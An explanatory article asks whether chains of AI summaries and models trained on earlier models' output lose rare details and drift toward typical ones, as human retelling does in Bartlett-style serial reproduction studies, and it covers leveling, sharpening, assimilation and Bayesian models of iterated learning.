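# Do chains of AI summaries and synthetic training data lose rare details and exaggerate typical ones, as human retelling does?

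## What kinds of chain are compared, and what would count as the same effect?

A transmission chain is a sequence in which each person or machine works from what the previous one produced, usually without seeing the original. Psychologists have used such chains since the early 1900s to study how messages change as people pass them on. Their best-known finding is that a story gets shorter as people retell it, loses its odd details and comes to resemble stories the tellers already know. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now form chains too. One model summarizes another's summary of a report, an agent continues from a summary of its own earlier work, and developers train new models on text that older models wrote. Experiments can test whether these chains change their material as human retelling does, but the question needs to be stated carefully because the chains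 pass on different kinds of material and "rare" has several meanings.

### The chains

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the classic experiments on chains of human retelling in *Remembering* (1932). *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes his method, called serial reproduction. One participant read a story and later wrote it out from memory. The next participant read only that version and reproduced it after 15 to 30 minutes, and so on. One of the stories was a Native American folk tale in which "something black" comes out of a dying man's mouth. In one chain this became a black thing that rushed out, then the man's soul, and finally a spirit that left the world.

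For a chain of summaries, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, supply a clear example. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, gave it to a language model and told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received that message, with the same instruction and no other information, and the process ran for 100 steps. In symbols,

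s(t+1) ~ T( s(t) | C ),

which means that the next text is a random draw from what the model T produces when it receives the current text and the fixed instruction C.

An AI agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps, can form a chain of this kind by itself. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the agent eventually has to shorten its working history. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the agent replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. If the user said at the start that no files may be deleted, and the summary omits this, the agent can lose the rule. The chain is not always strict, because one variant in the same paper also saves the old history to a file on disk. The agent can then go back to the original, which nobody in Bartlett's chains could do.

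In a chain of training, each model after the first learns from text that the previous model wrote. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million news reports by human journalists, has it write a million more, and trains a second model on those. Each such round is a generation. The chain passes on a way of writing reports, including how often each kind of event appears in them, rather than any single report. The entry on iterated learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) groups this case with the handing down of languages and music, where each person learns from the behavior of someone who learned in the same way. That is probably a closer human parallel than retelling. A child who learns a language forms habits from its parents' sentences rather than repeating them, and then produces new sentences from which others learn.

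### How a language model produces text and learns from it

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

If a model could continue "The wedding took place in a" only with "church" (60% probability), "garden" (30%) or "barn" (10%), about one wedding in ten would take place in a barn over many runs. A setting called temperature changes these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, but at T = 0.5 "church" rises to about 78%, while "garden" falls to about 20% and "barn" to about 2%. A temperature below 1 therefore makes unusual words rarer even when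 the model has learned their true frequency exactly. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran their chains at a temperature of 1, so this effect cannot explain their results.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which number in the billions in large models. During training, the software compares the model's prediction at each point in a text with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. These adjustments accumulate, so a phrase that occurs ten thousand times changes the probabilities far more than one that occurs once, which has hardly any effect. The trained model keeps the altered probabilities but not the text itself, except for passages it has memorized. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers, which changes the probabilities for reasons unrelated to how common anything is.

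Text in a prompt, by contrast, does not change the model's parameters and affects only the output that follows it. That effect can still be strong. For example, a model can copy a very unusual surname from its prompt letter by letter, however improbable the name would be without the prompt.

In a summary chain, the message changes while the model's learned patterns stay fixed, whereas in a training chain the patterns themselves change from one generation to the next. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, between chains of "frozen" models and chains of retrained ones. Human retelling belongs with the frozen chains, because hearing one folk tale hardly changes what an adult expects of stories.

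### Leveling, sharpening and assimilation

Three terms from psychology describe what happens to a message in a chain. An invented news item shows the difference between them:

> A goat set off the fire alarm at the town hall on Tuesday. The mayor, who was conducting a wedding, moved the ceremony to the car park. Firefighters found no smoke and left after twenty minutes.

Leveling is the loss of details. A teller might pass the item on as "A goat set off a fire alarm during a wedding at the town hall." This version leaves out Tuesday, the mayor, the car park and the firefighters, but everything in it is still true.

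Sharpening means that the surviving details become more prominent. The goat was one of about ten details and is now one of four, so the item has become a story about a goat. A later teller may exaggerate further by describing several goats running through the ceremony.

In assimilation, the teller changes details to fit what they expect. For example, they might retell the item as "Firefighters put out a small fire at a church wedding," adding the fire and the church because people associate alarms with fires and weddings with churches.

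Exaggerating the typical corresponds most closely to this last change, assimilation. Sharpening often favors odd details. In a 1945 paper (reprinted in Schramm, *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, 1960), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists who studied wartime rumor, reported that the unusual word "remonstrating" survived a whole series of retellings because it caught each listener's attention. In their standard example of assimilation, retelling moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner, where Americans expected drugstores to be. But sharpening can also make typical details more prominent without altering them. Allport and Postman saw listeners seize on familiar symbols, and a church and a cross, minor items in one picture, were among the things people reported most often.

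Bartlett used different terms. He called it conventionalization when foreign material takes on the familiar patterns of the group that receives it, and rationalization when a teller supplies an explanation that makes a puzzling element acceptable. The first term came from his mentor, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Bartlett's Intellectual Biography*, conventionalization remained Bartlett's main concern through the 1920s.

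The terms leveling and sharpening come from German research on memory for shapes. In 1922 Friedrich Wulf, in *Über die Veränderung von Vorstellungen (Gedächtnis und Gestalt)*, used the words *Nivellierung* and *Präzisierung* for changes in figures that people redrew from memory. Six observers each redrew the same simple figures after half a minute, a day, a week and sometimes longer, so the study involved no chain of people. Wulf was testing a claim by the psychologist G. E. Müller that memory images grow vaguer with time and so become more alike. He counted 70 series of drawings in which some peculiarity of the figure grew stronger and 69 in which it weakened, which counts against a general fading.

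Wulf also had a separate word for changes that make a figure look more like a familiar object. Gibson (1929), in *The Reproduction of Visually Perceived Forms*, translates it as "normalizing" and contrasts it with "emphasizing", in which the observer notices a departure from the norm and exaggerates it. Normalizing can strengthen or weaken a feature, depending on where the figure started, which is a good reason not to treat "more typical" and "sharper" as synonyms.

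Allport and Postman borrowed the terms leveling and sharpening to describe messages passed between people, and added assimilation as the cause of both. They acknowledged Wulf, Gibson and Bartlett as forerunners and admitted that the field had not agreed on its terms. Wulf had used sharpening to mean a measurable exaggeration, but Allport and Postman defined it as "the reciprocal of leveling", so that whatever remains after other details have gone counts as sharpened. By that definition every summary shows sharpening, so finding it in a machine chain is no evidence that the chain resembles human memory. They also defined assimilation broadly, to include the way habits and interests decide which details disappear. The narrower sense, in which a detail must change, is more useful here because it separates distortion from loss.

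### Three meanings of "rare"

A detail can be rare because it is unfamiliar to the person telling the story, and what is unfamiliar varies from person to person. A mayor conducting a wedding is routine in France but would surprise someone who has only seen church weddings. Bartlett chose foreign folk tales because he wanted to see what his Cambridge participants would do with unfamiliar material.

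A detail can also be peripheral, meaning that the text would make the same point without it. "On Tuesday" is peripheral in the goat story, but Tuesdays are familiar, and the phrase must be one of the most common in journalism.

Finally, an event can be infrequent in a large collection of texts. Few stories in any news archive involve a goat setting off a fire alarm, but the goat is the main point of this item, so any sensible summary would keep it.

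People retelling a story mainly lose unfamiliar and peripheral details. Summary chains mainly lose peripheral ones, because the model is asked to keep only the important parts. In training chains, the details at risk are the infrequent ones. Perez and colleagues, summarizing earlier work on models trained on their predecessors' output, say that such chains sometimes collapse toward the most likely outputs, while the tails of the original distribution (its low-frequency outputs) disappear. For example, if a model writes a thousand reports and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning the goat, there is a 37% chance that none of them does, in which case the next model will have no mention to learn from.

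The different meanings of "rare" are related in a language model. Content that is infrequent in the training text tends to become improbable in the output, and low probability is the closest equivalent a model has to unfamiliarity. But later training also shapes those probabilities, and a prompt can override them. A summary chain that drops dates and a training chain that loses unusual events may therefore have little in common, even if both could accurately be described as losing rare content.

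### Four tests

Four tests can show whether a machine chain changes its material in the same pattern as human retelling. They do not identify the cause, since a person who forgets and a model with the full message in its prompt could produce similar results for different reasons.

One test is whether a chain loses some kinds of detail more than others. Any chain that shortens a text loses details, even if it drops them at random. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in their library article, in twelve categories that range from personal names to hedges. If loss were random, each category should keep about the same share of its details, which gives a usable baseline. Selective loss alone is weak evidence of the same effect, however, because a competent editor is selective too. Allport and Postman asked participants to repeat everything as accurately as they could, whereas the models were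 instructed to choose what to keep. Stronger evidence would come from comparing two equally important details, one expected and one unexpected, to see which is lost first.

The surviving content must also move toward what the teller expects. Any outcome can be called the expected one afterwards, so the experimenter has to measure expectation separately, for instance by having people or models write wedding reports with no source text and counting how often a church appears. Perez and colleagues prefer not to assume that language models have prior expectations in the human sense, but this count does not require that assumption. Deletion alone can also make a text more typical, so evidence of assimilation has to come from details that were altered, not deleted. For example, removing the goat turns the item into an ordinary false alarm without changing any other detail.

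Convergence is the next requirement: chains that begin with different texts should end up alike. Perez and colleagues measure it by starting chains from 20 human-written texts that differ widely in some property, such as how toxic the language is, and fitting a straight line,

final value = I + s × initial value.

The slope s measures how much of the difference between starting texts survives the chain, from almost none when s is near 0 to nearly all when s is near 1. With I = 0.1 and s = 0.2, texts that start at 0.9 and 0.1 finish at 0.28 and 0.12. A text that starts at I/(1 − s), here 0.125, stays there, and the others move toward it, so this point is called an attractor. Running the chain many times on one article cannot reveal this convergence, because every run starts at the same point. Some convergence is uninteresting, since two stories will agree if each has shrunk to "something happened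 at a building".

The last test is whether the change grows with the number of steps. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, argue that a small bias in each person's memory should accumulate along a chain until the result reflects the members' shared expectations. If changes did not accumulate, studying a chain would add nothing to studying a single retelling. Perez and colleagues therefore compare the texts at each later step with those after the first, and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The growth need not be steady. Allport and Postman found that most loss came early and then slowed, because a short, plain statement is easy to repeat. But if all the change happens at the first step, the chain fails the test, however much was lost.

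## What do people lose and change when they retell a story in a chain?

Bartlett came to chains of retelling through anthropology. Rivers and his circle held that cultures change mainly through contact with other cultures, and Bartlett wanted to know what happens in people's minds when a group takes over a foreign story or design. He ran most of the experiments for that purpose, years before *Remembering* appeared, as Ost and Costall explain in *Misremembering Bartlett*. A chain of English readers passing on a Native American tale was a small model of such contact. In his chapter on the method, reissued in *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), Bartlett wrote that borrowed material settles into a different conventional form in each group, until versions with a common origin can look unrelated.

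### Bartlett's stories and pictures

"The War of the Ghosts" is hard for a European reader to follow. Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals and hear war cries. Warriors in a canoe ask them to join a raid, and one of them agrees. During the fight, he hears a warrior say that he, the young man, is wounded. He does not feel ill, and he decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home, tells people what happened, and dies at sunrise, when something black comes out of his mouth. The story never explains how the ghosts, the wound and the death are connected.

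In Bartlett's chains, folk tales shrank to little more than their gist. English participants dropped supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced them with familiar ones, as Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) recount in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. Even so, participants retold the folk tales more accurately than any of Bartlett's other material, such as descriptions of sporting events. Bartlett thought this was because people already know how a folk tale usually goes, and this outline helps them recall the content. A strange story can therefore survive better than an ordinary account if its form is familiar.

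His most vivid examples were pictures. Xu and Griffiths reprint a series in which an Egyptian hieroglyph that already resembled an owl turns into an owl and then into a cat. Another series began with an ambiguous drawing captioned "portrait d'homme" (portrait of a man) and ended with a simple, conventional face after nine reproductions.

Yet Bartlett also noticed in his picture chains "a strong tendency to preserve apparently trivial or disconnected detail", a remark that Ost and Costall think later psychologists forgot. They infer from his theory that people should change material that differs from what they expect but is close enough to absorb, and mostly preserve material that already matches their expectations or resembles nothing familiar. If they are right, the town hall wedding in the goat story could easily become a church wedding, while the goat at a fire alarm should be fairly safe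 from distortion because it has no usual version to turn into.

Bartlett's book cannot settle the question, because he printed sample chains and gave no totals. Readers cannot tell how many other chains went differently.

### One person's memory and a chain of people

Bartlett also used a method called repeated reproduction, in which one person recalls the same story several times over weeks, months or years. Because that person has read the original, they may remember a detail on the third attempt that they left out on the second. In a chain, the third person has never seen the original, so a detail that the second person omits is lost unless someone guesses it.

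For decades, researchers who tried to replicate Bartlett's repeated reproduction results failed, partly because of the timing of their tests. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, compared Bartlett's findings with those of an earlier psychologist, Philip Ballard, whose participants had recalled more poetry on later tests than on earlier ones. They attributed the difference mainly to the interval between tests. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, later replicated Bartlett's results by following his procedure closely, testing people on "The War of the Ghosts" after 15 minutes, after a week and, where possible, after six months.

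Henry Roediger and colleagues compared the two methods in *Bartlett revisited* (2014). They used lists of words that all relate to one missing word, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" for "sleep". People often recall the missing word with confidence, so it is a convenient measure of how much expectation adds to memory. The number of correct words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. Recall of the missing words held steady under both methods.

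An added word can make up a growing share of what people recall simply because they forget other words. Suppose the first person in a chain recalls eight words from the list and adds "sleep", which makes up one ninth of the recalled words. If a later person recalls only four of the listed words and still includes "sleep", its share rises to one fifth. The recalled list has moved toward its theme, although nobody has become more likely to make the mistake. In the experiment, the proportion of missing words such as "sleep" rose significantly along the chain for this reason. A researcher who reported only proportions could therefore mistake steady forgetting for growing distortion.

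Some apparent memory errors are guesses. Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson, in *Some experiments relating to Bartlett's theory of remembering* (1967), found that people recalling "The War of the Ghosts" made fewer errors when the instructions stressed accuracy. Participants who want to give a complete story fill gaps with plausible details, and stricter instructions make them leave the gaps unfilled. Gauld and Stephenson tested individuals, but their finding also applies to chains, because the next person cannot tell a guess from a memory. The amount of distortion in a chain therefore depends partly on the experimenter's instructions.

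### Attempts to repeat the portrait series

Textbooks often use the "portrait d'homme" drawings to show that people remember an unclear image as more like a familiar one. Carbon and Albrecht, in *Bartlett's schema theory*, tested the series in 2012, apparently for the first time. Seven students rated Bartlett's first six reproductions, without the caption, from 1 (not face-like at all) to 7 (very face-like). The average rose from 3.00 for the first drawing to 6.57 for the sixth, so the published drawings do become more face-like, as Bartlett described.

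Their own participants' drawings did not follow it.

| Experiment | Procedure | Participants | First drawing | Sixth drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each person redraws the same picture from memory, weekly | 53 | 3.04 | 2.84 |
| 2 | Chains, 15 minutes between seeing and drawing | 177 | 4.01 | 3.29 |
| 3 | Chains, with the instruction to draw "the face" | 36 | 3.21 | 2.57 |
| 4 | As in experiment 3, but with a delay of 24 hours | 6 | 1.86 | 1.14 |
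| 5 | Repeated drawing by one person, with the instruction to draw "a face" | 2 | 3.64 | 4.57 |

The last two columns give the average face-likeness. Only the change in experiment 2 was statistically significant, and it went the wrong way.

Carbon and Albrecht suspected that the caption had influenced Bartlett's participants, since every drawing in his series repeats it. In experiment 2, only 13 of 498 drawings showed any trace of the caption. In experiment 3, 29 of the 36 participants copied it. The drawings with the caption looked more like faces than the few without it, but they still did not become more face-like from one step to the next.

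The second experiment provides the main evidence here, because the third had only one chain for each of six starting pictures and the fourth had one chain in all, so either could have missed a modest trend. Two of the six chains in the third experiment ended clearly more face-like than they began, one rising from 1.14 to 3.14 and the other from 4.29 to 5.57. A psychologist who had published only those two would have seemed to confirm Bartlett. Carbon and Albrecht quote Roediger and a colleague, who called some of Bartlett's experiments "hardly more than controlled anecdotes", and the description seems fair for this series.

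The failure concerns drawings, so it is weak evidence about stories. But it means that an attractive sequence of examples, from people or machines, is poor evidence of a general drift.

### Rumors in the laboratory

In the 1945 paper that Schramm reprints, Allport and Postman describe a larger set of experiments, with more than forty groups that included students, soldiers in training, hospital patients, police officials and schoolchildren. They projected a detailed picture, such as a battle or a subway car scene, onto a screen. Someone who could see it gave about twenty details about it to a participant who could not. That participant told a second, who told a third, and so on through six or seven people, while an audience compared each version with the picture. Since nobody in the chain saw the picture, the results concern hearsay and cannot show what eyewitnesses misperceive.

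About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six tellings, averaged over eleven of the experiments. There was almost no delay between hearing and telling, and Allport and Postman remarked that a group could lose in minutes what one person's memory loses in weeks. The steep loss at the start is weak evidence that the messages stabilized as they got shorter, because a constant rate of loss would also produce it. If every teller dropped a fifth of what they heard, twenty details would shrink to 16, 13, 10, 8 and 7. The last two versions in each chain resembled each other more than any earlier pair did, which is better evidence that short messages stabilize.

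Both the losses and the changes were selective. Retellers usually turned a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives into one carrying medical supplies. They changed kilometers on signposts to miles. They added a chaplain and more casualties to the battle scene, but never anything foreign to a battle, such as a ballet dancer. In the most notorious case, the picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, but in more than half of the experiments, the final report put the razor in the Black man's hand. Allport and Postman thought this shift might express hostility in some participants, but that a familiar stereotype could produce it in people who had none.

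What counted as expected, or as worth keeping, also varied with the group, so the chains did not all move toward a single typical version. Police officers built their whole account around the officer in the picture and made his nightstick the main object of the dispute. Some groups of women, but no groups of men, turned a scene in which dresses were a minor detail into a story about dresses. Black participants almost always avoided mentioning skin color. One who heard about "a Negro zoot-suiter" told the next person about a man in a zoot suit, "possibly a Negro".

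Allport and Postman conceded that their laboratory chains differed from real rumors in five ways. The participants spoke before an audience, tried to be accurate, could not question the person who told them the story, repeated it at once, and had no personal stake in it. Allport and Postman argued that all of these differences except the ban on questions should make the laboratory version more accurate than a real rumor.

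That argument works for distortion but not for loss. Without an audience, participants passed on twice as many details on average. A nervous speaker who says less makes fewer mistakes but also leaves more out, so the audience may have reduced distortion while increasing loss. The 70% figure applies to this particular setup, not to human retelling in general. Bartlett acknowledged a similar problem with his own method. Ost and Costall report that he was certain experimental conditions strongly encourage people to abbreviate, and he knew that writing out a story alone is very different from telling it to listeners.

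Allport and Postman maintained that exaggeration in rumors nearly always enlarges some feature that was there at the start, and they rejected the popular idea that rumors swell like snowballs. One of their own wartime examples fits this account badly. After a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, a rumor claimed that an American ship had been torpedoed with thousands of nurses on board. It is hard to see what in the original event the nurses could have enlarged. In *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor*, DeFleur (1962) distinguished two patterns in the research on how rumors change, and linked leveling, sharpening and assimilation to the laboratory.

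Outside the laboratory, some stories hardly change. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* contrasts texts that break down quickly in experimental chains with oral folktales that have stayed fairly stable for centuries or even millennia. Bartlett wrote in 1923 that within a group a story often keeps both its theme and its wording. A likely reason is that people in a community, unlike those in a strict chain, hear a tale many times and from several tellers, and can object when someone gets it wrong.

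### How expected details gain ground

In the more controlled studies, researchers decide in advance which details count as expected. For *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, Kashima (2000) wrote a story about a man and a woman whose actions partly matched and partly contradicted gender stereotypes, and sent it through chains of five people. Conflicting evidence prompted the study. Individuals often remember behavior that contradicts a stereotype better than behavior that fits it, presumably because it surprises them, but the older chain experiments suggested the reverse.

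Kashima saw both results in the same chains. Under some circumstances, people near the start reproduced more of the details that contradicted the stereotype. Toward the end, the details that fitted it had survived better, regardless of what had happened earlier. He suggested that people in a chain favor information they already share.

An invented example shows how such a reversal can arise. Suppose each teller passes on a surprising detail 80% of the time and an expected one only 75% of the time. After one telling, the surprising detail is more likely to be in the story. But once someone omits it, later tellers are unlikely to think of it, whereas they may supply a missing expected detail unprompted. If each teller does so 20% of the time, the expected detail is more likely to be present from the third telling on, and after five tellings its chance is 47%, against 33% for the surprising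 one. Xu and Griffiths's formal account of accumulating bias generalizes this reasoning. An experiment with only one or two steps could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about stereotypes.

Other studies also find that expected details survive better, though not always for the same reason. *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Anthony Lyons and Kashima in which chains of four people retold a story in writing. The story had equal numbers of sentences for and against a stereotype. The writers favored the sentences that fitted the stereotype when they believed that most of their group shared it. In that case they were choosing what to tell their readers rather than forgetting the rest. Lyons and Kashima (2006), in *Maintaining stereotypes in communication*, therefore used 20 further chains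 of four to examine how much memory contributes apart from such social considerations.

The advantage also appears in speech. *Transmitting stereotype-relevant information in conversation* tested face-to-face retelling in two experiments with Chinese undergraduates, each with 40 people in ten chains of four. One group retold a research report about men of the Tchambuli, a people of New Guinea, and the other retold a fictional story about a football player. The article reports more stereotype-consistent than inconsistent content in both, so the effect does not depend on writing or on fiction.

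### Unusual details that survive

Ghosts have lasted in folklore, which suggests that retelling doesn't simply favor the familiar. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof tested in 2001 which kinds of strangeness survive by sending three kinds of item through chains. Ordinary items agreed with everyday assumptions about objects, living things and minds. Bizarre items were highly unusual but broke none of these assumptions. A man who owns four hundred umbrellas would be bizarre in this sense. Minimally counterintuitive items broke a few of the assumptions. The standard example is a ghost, which has a mind like a person's but can pass through walls.

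The minimally counterintuitive items survived significantly better than both the ordinary and the bizarre ones. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which improbable details are lost first, because the ghost and the umbrella collector are both improbable, but only the ghost had an advantage. Breaking a basic assumption seems to make an item easier to remember, while being rare does not seem to be enough.

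Bartlett's participants, however, dropped the supernatural parts of "The War of the Ghosts." Mesoudi and Whiten cite later work by Ara Norenzayan and colleagues in which too many counterintuitive elements made a narrative harder to remember. They also point out that a belief is counterintuitive only to people who hold the assumption it violates, so which exceptions are memorable depends on what people expect. Bartlett's story contains several supernatural events with no evident connection for an English reader. People might have remembered a single ghost better in an otherwise ordinary story. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody can confirm it from Bartlett's published examples.

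Subject matter also affects what people pass on. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar found in 2006 that people passed on information about social interactions more faithfully than comparable non-social information. A 2024 review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, adds that chain studies have found that negative content survives better than positive content. Neither advantage requires the content to be typical, so people may well keep retelling a quarrel at a wedding after they have dropped the date and the color of the flowers.

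Negative content does not always have an advantage, however. Kashima and Kostopoulos (2004), in *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping*, gave chains of five people a story with positive and negative information about the participants' own group. The negative information generally soon dropped out, so people apparently favor bad news less when it is about their own group.

Chains can also preserve the effect of a story while its facts change. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* compares how surprising readers find stories before and after retelling. Stories kept their level of surprise, whether high or low, even where the events changed. A teller who forgets one odd event may replace it with another that is just as odd. The chain then loses a detail and gains a false one without making the story more typical.

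In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier passed information about the benefits and harms of a disputed antibacterial agent along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and they differed more and more from chain to chain. Participants reshaped the message to fit their own view of the danger, which then influenced the next person. As a result, the sense of risk was passed on more faithfully than the facts. In computer simulations of this process, small initial leanings became more extreme, so a balanced message could become alarming in a population that was already worried and reassuring in a relaxed one.

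### The human pattern to compare with

Loss of detail is the best-supported finding. It appears in Bartlett's stories, Allport and Postman's descriptions and Roediger's word lists. Mesoudi and Whiten report that chain experiments in the two decades after 1932 largely agreed with Bartlett. In their own 2004 experiment, accounts of everyday events also became more abstract along the chain. An account of ordering, eating and paying might become "they went to a restaurant". But any summary is shorter and more general than its source, so these changes are a weak benchmark for comparing AI summaries with human retelling.

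A better benchmark is the growing survival advantage of expected details over unexpected ones of similar importance. Several experiments with stereotypes found this advantage, in both writing and speech. Kashima's reversal is a distinctive form of it, in which surprising details may survive better in the first retelling but worse by the fifth. The benchmark concerns only which details survive, so it holds even if nobody adds anything false. Sometimes a detail itself changes, which is assimilation in the narrow sense, as happened with the razor and the medical supplies. How often this happens is much less certain, because it varies with the instructions, the group and the material, and the portrait series shows how easily a few good examples can make it seem more common than it is.

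People with different expectations change the same message in different directions, so human chains do not reliably converge on one version. They also do not lose unusual content in order of its rarity. The benchmark should therefore include neither pattern. A machine chain that removed the ghost as readily as the four hundred umbrellas would differ from the human chains in Barrett and Nyhof's experiment, no matter how typical its final text was.

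## Why should a chain drift toward what its members expect?

In the stereotype experiments, retelling increased the proportion of expected details to unexpected ones. Random errors of memory would not produce this drift, because some tellers would make the town hall wedding grander and others plainer, and over many chains the changes would cancel out. Xu and Griffiths explain such drift by treating memory as a kind of inference. Someone who remembers a thing only hazily can be more accurate on average by combining that memory with what they know about similar things. However, only the first person in a chain sees the original, while every person adds general knowledge, so the retellings move toward what people expect.

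### A chain of imperfect memories

Suppose a story mentions a wedding with 100 guests, and everyone in the chain thinks weddings usually have about 50. Xu and Griffiths describe this expectation, called the prior, as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ0 and variance σ0². The variance measures how widely people think the number of guests can vary. People also take in the number imprecisely, so a person's impression x scatters around the true value with variance σx².

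Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of getting this impression if that value were true. With two bell curves the result is a third, the posterior, and its center is

λx + (1 − λ)μ0, where λ = 1 / (1 + σx²/σ0²).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the person relies on the message. If the variance of the impression is a quarter of the variance of the prior, λ is 0.8, and someone who hears "100 guests" will on average remember 90. The next person hears 90 and applies the same rule:

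x(n+1) = λ x(n) + (1 − λ)μ0 + random error,

where x(n) is the value after n steps and the error averages zero. Each step multiplies the distance from the expected value by λ, so if the original value is x0, the average after n steps is

λ^n x0 + (1 − λ^n) μ0.

With λ = 0.8, x0 = 100 and μ0 = 50, the number of guests falls from 100 to 90, 82, 75.6, 70.5 and 66.4 over five retellings. Each retelling removes a fifth of the remaining excess over 50, so five remove about two thirds of the original excess.

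This formula has the same form as the straight line that Perez and colleagues fit to their chains of language models. With λ^n as the slope, their attractor is μ0. The Bayesian theory also explains why the attractor lies where it does.

It also predicts how fast a chain moves. The vaguer the impression, the smaller λ is and the faster the chain loses the original. That may help to explain why ghosts survive retelling better than umbrella collectors. If a ghost holds the listener's attention, its λ might be 0.95, and after five steps it would keep 77% of its distance from what listeners expect. With a λ of 0.7, it would keep 17%.

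A language model with the whole message in its prompt has a nearly perfect impression of it. With λ = 0.99, the wedding would still have about 97.5 guests after five steps. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect drift when a model only has to copy a text. It matters when a summary leaves a detail vague or unsaid and the next model has to infer it.

### Testing the theory with fish

Xu and Griffiths tested the model on the width of a fish, which is simpler than a story. They taught two groups of Berkeley students to recognize fish from a fish farm. The farm's fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish on a screen for half a second and adjusted a second fish until it seemed to match. The next student saw fish with the widths that the previous one had set. Each group formed a chain of 18 people, who passed on 120 fish that started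 at evenly spaced widths.

In a second experiment, each person unknowingly received their own earlier answers, mixed with other fish, for 40 rounds. A third experiment repeated this without training.

| Chain | Average width in training | Average width at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, narrow training | 3.66 cm | 3.20 cm |
| Different people, wide training | 4.72 cm | 3.68 cm |
| Same person, narrow training | 3.66 cm | 3.32 cm |
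| Same person, wide training | 4.72 cm | 4.01 cm |
| Same person, no training | none | 3.54 cm |

The groups with different training ended at different widths, in the direction the theory predicts. In the untrained group, the fish narrowed by 2.21 cm on average in chains that began with a very wide one and widened by 0.91 cm in chains that began with a very narrow one, so the chains did not simply shrink every fish.

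All four trained groups nevertheless ended below the average they had learned. Xu and Griffiths suggest that people combined the training with an older belief, seen in the untrained group, that fish are narrower. This fits the wide training, where both results lie between the untrained group's 3.54 cm and the learned average of 4.72 cm. But the groups with narrow training ended at 3.20 and 3.32 cm, which is below both the untrained group's 3.54 cm and the learned average of 3.66 cm, so combining the two can't explain their results.

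A small constant error could account for the difference. If everyone set the fish too narrow by a small amount b, the chain would settle at μ0 − b/(1 − λ) instead of μ0. With λ = 0.8, an error of only 0.06 cm per person would shift the end of the chain by 0.3 cm. The end point of a chain therefore reflects any consistent habit of its members, not just their expectations. A language model that slightly shortens or softens every message could make a chain drift in the same way.

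In the second and third experiments, Xu and Griffiths also excluded participants whose chains did not converge. The convergence of the remaining chains is therefore not evidence for the theory, but the difference between the training groups still is.

A fourth experiment tested whether chains always drift toward a single average. Participants learned that red and blue fish had different typical widths. When they could see the colors, 34 of 35 people produced chains whose final widths formed two clusters. When all the fish were gray, 18 of 34 people still produced two clusters. A chain can thus have more than one typical form to settle into.

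### Learners who sample and learners who choose the best answer

Three years earlier, Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, had proved a more general result that does not depend on bell curves. Each learner in their chains hears some utterances, works out how probable each possible language is, adopts one and speaks to the next learner. All the learners share a prior. If they sample, adopting each language with a probability equal to their belief in it, the share of learners who speak each language in the long run equals its prior probability.

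If 60% of the current speakers across many chains use language A, and the learners' prior also gives A a probability of 60%, then the utterances in circulation have the mix that the learners expect. Some utterances push learners toward A and others push them away from it, but these effects balance across the chains, so 60% of the next generation also adopt A. If the chains start with any other mix, the prior pulls A's share closer to 60% at each step.

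The result changes if every learner is instead a maximizer, who always adopts the most probable language. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, the two languages apply the same word to overlapping sets of objects. Suppose they agree about half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and each learner observes a speaker's response to one object. If the languages agree about that object, the response doesn't help the learner tell them apart, so the learner relies on the prior. A sampler then adopts A 60% of the time, while a maximizer always adopts it.

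A maximizer who learns from a speaker of B therefore switches to A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. One who learns from a speaker of A switches to B only when the object is informative and the speaker makes a mistake, which has probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. In the long run, the share of A is 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.025), or about 95%. That share would be the same if the prior favored A by only 51% to 49%, whereas samplers would end at 51%.

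A chain of samplers thus drifts to what its members expect and stops there. If they expect one wedding in ten to take place in a barn, then in the long run a tenth of the weddings in their stories will. Typical details become more common than anyone expects only if the members favor the most probable answer.

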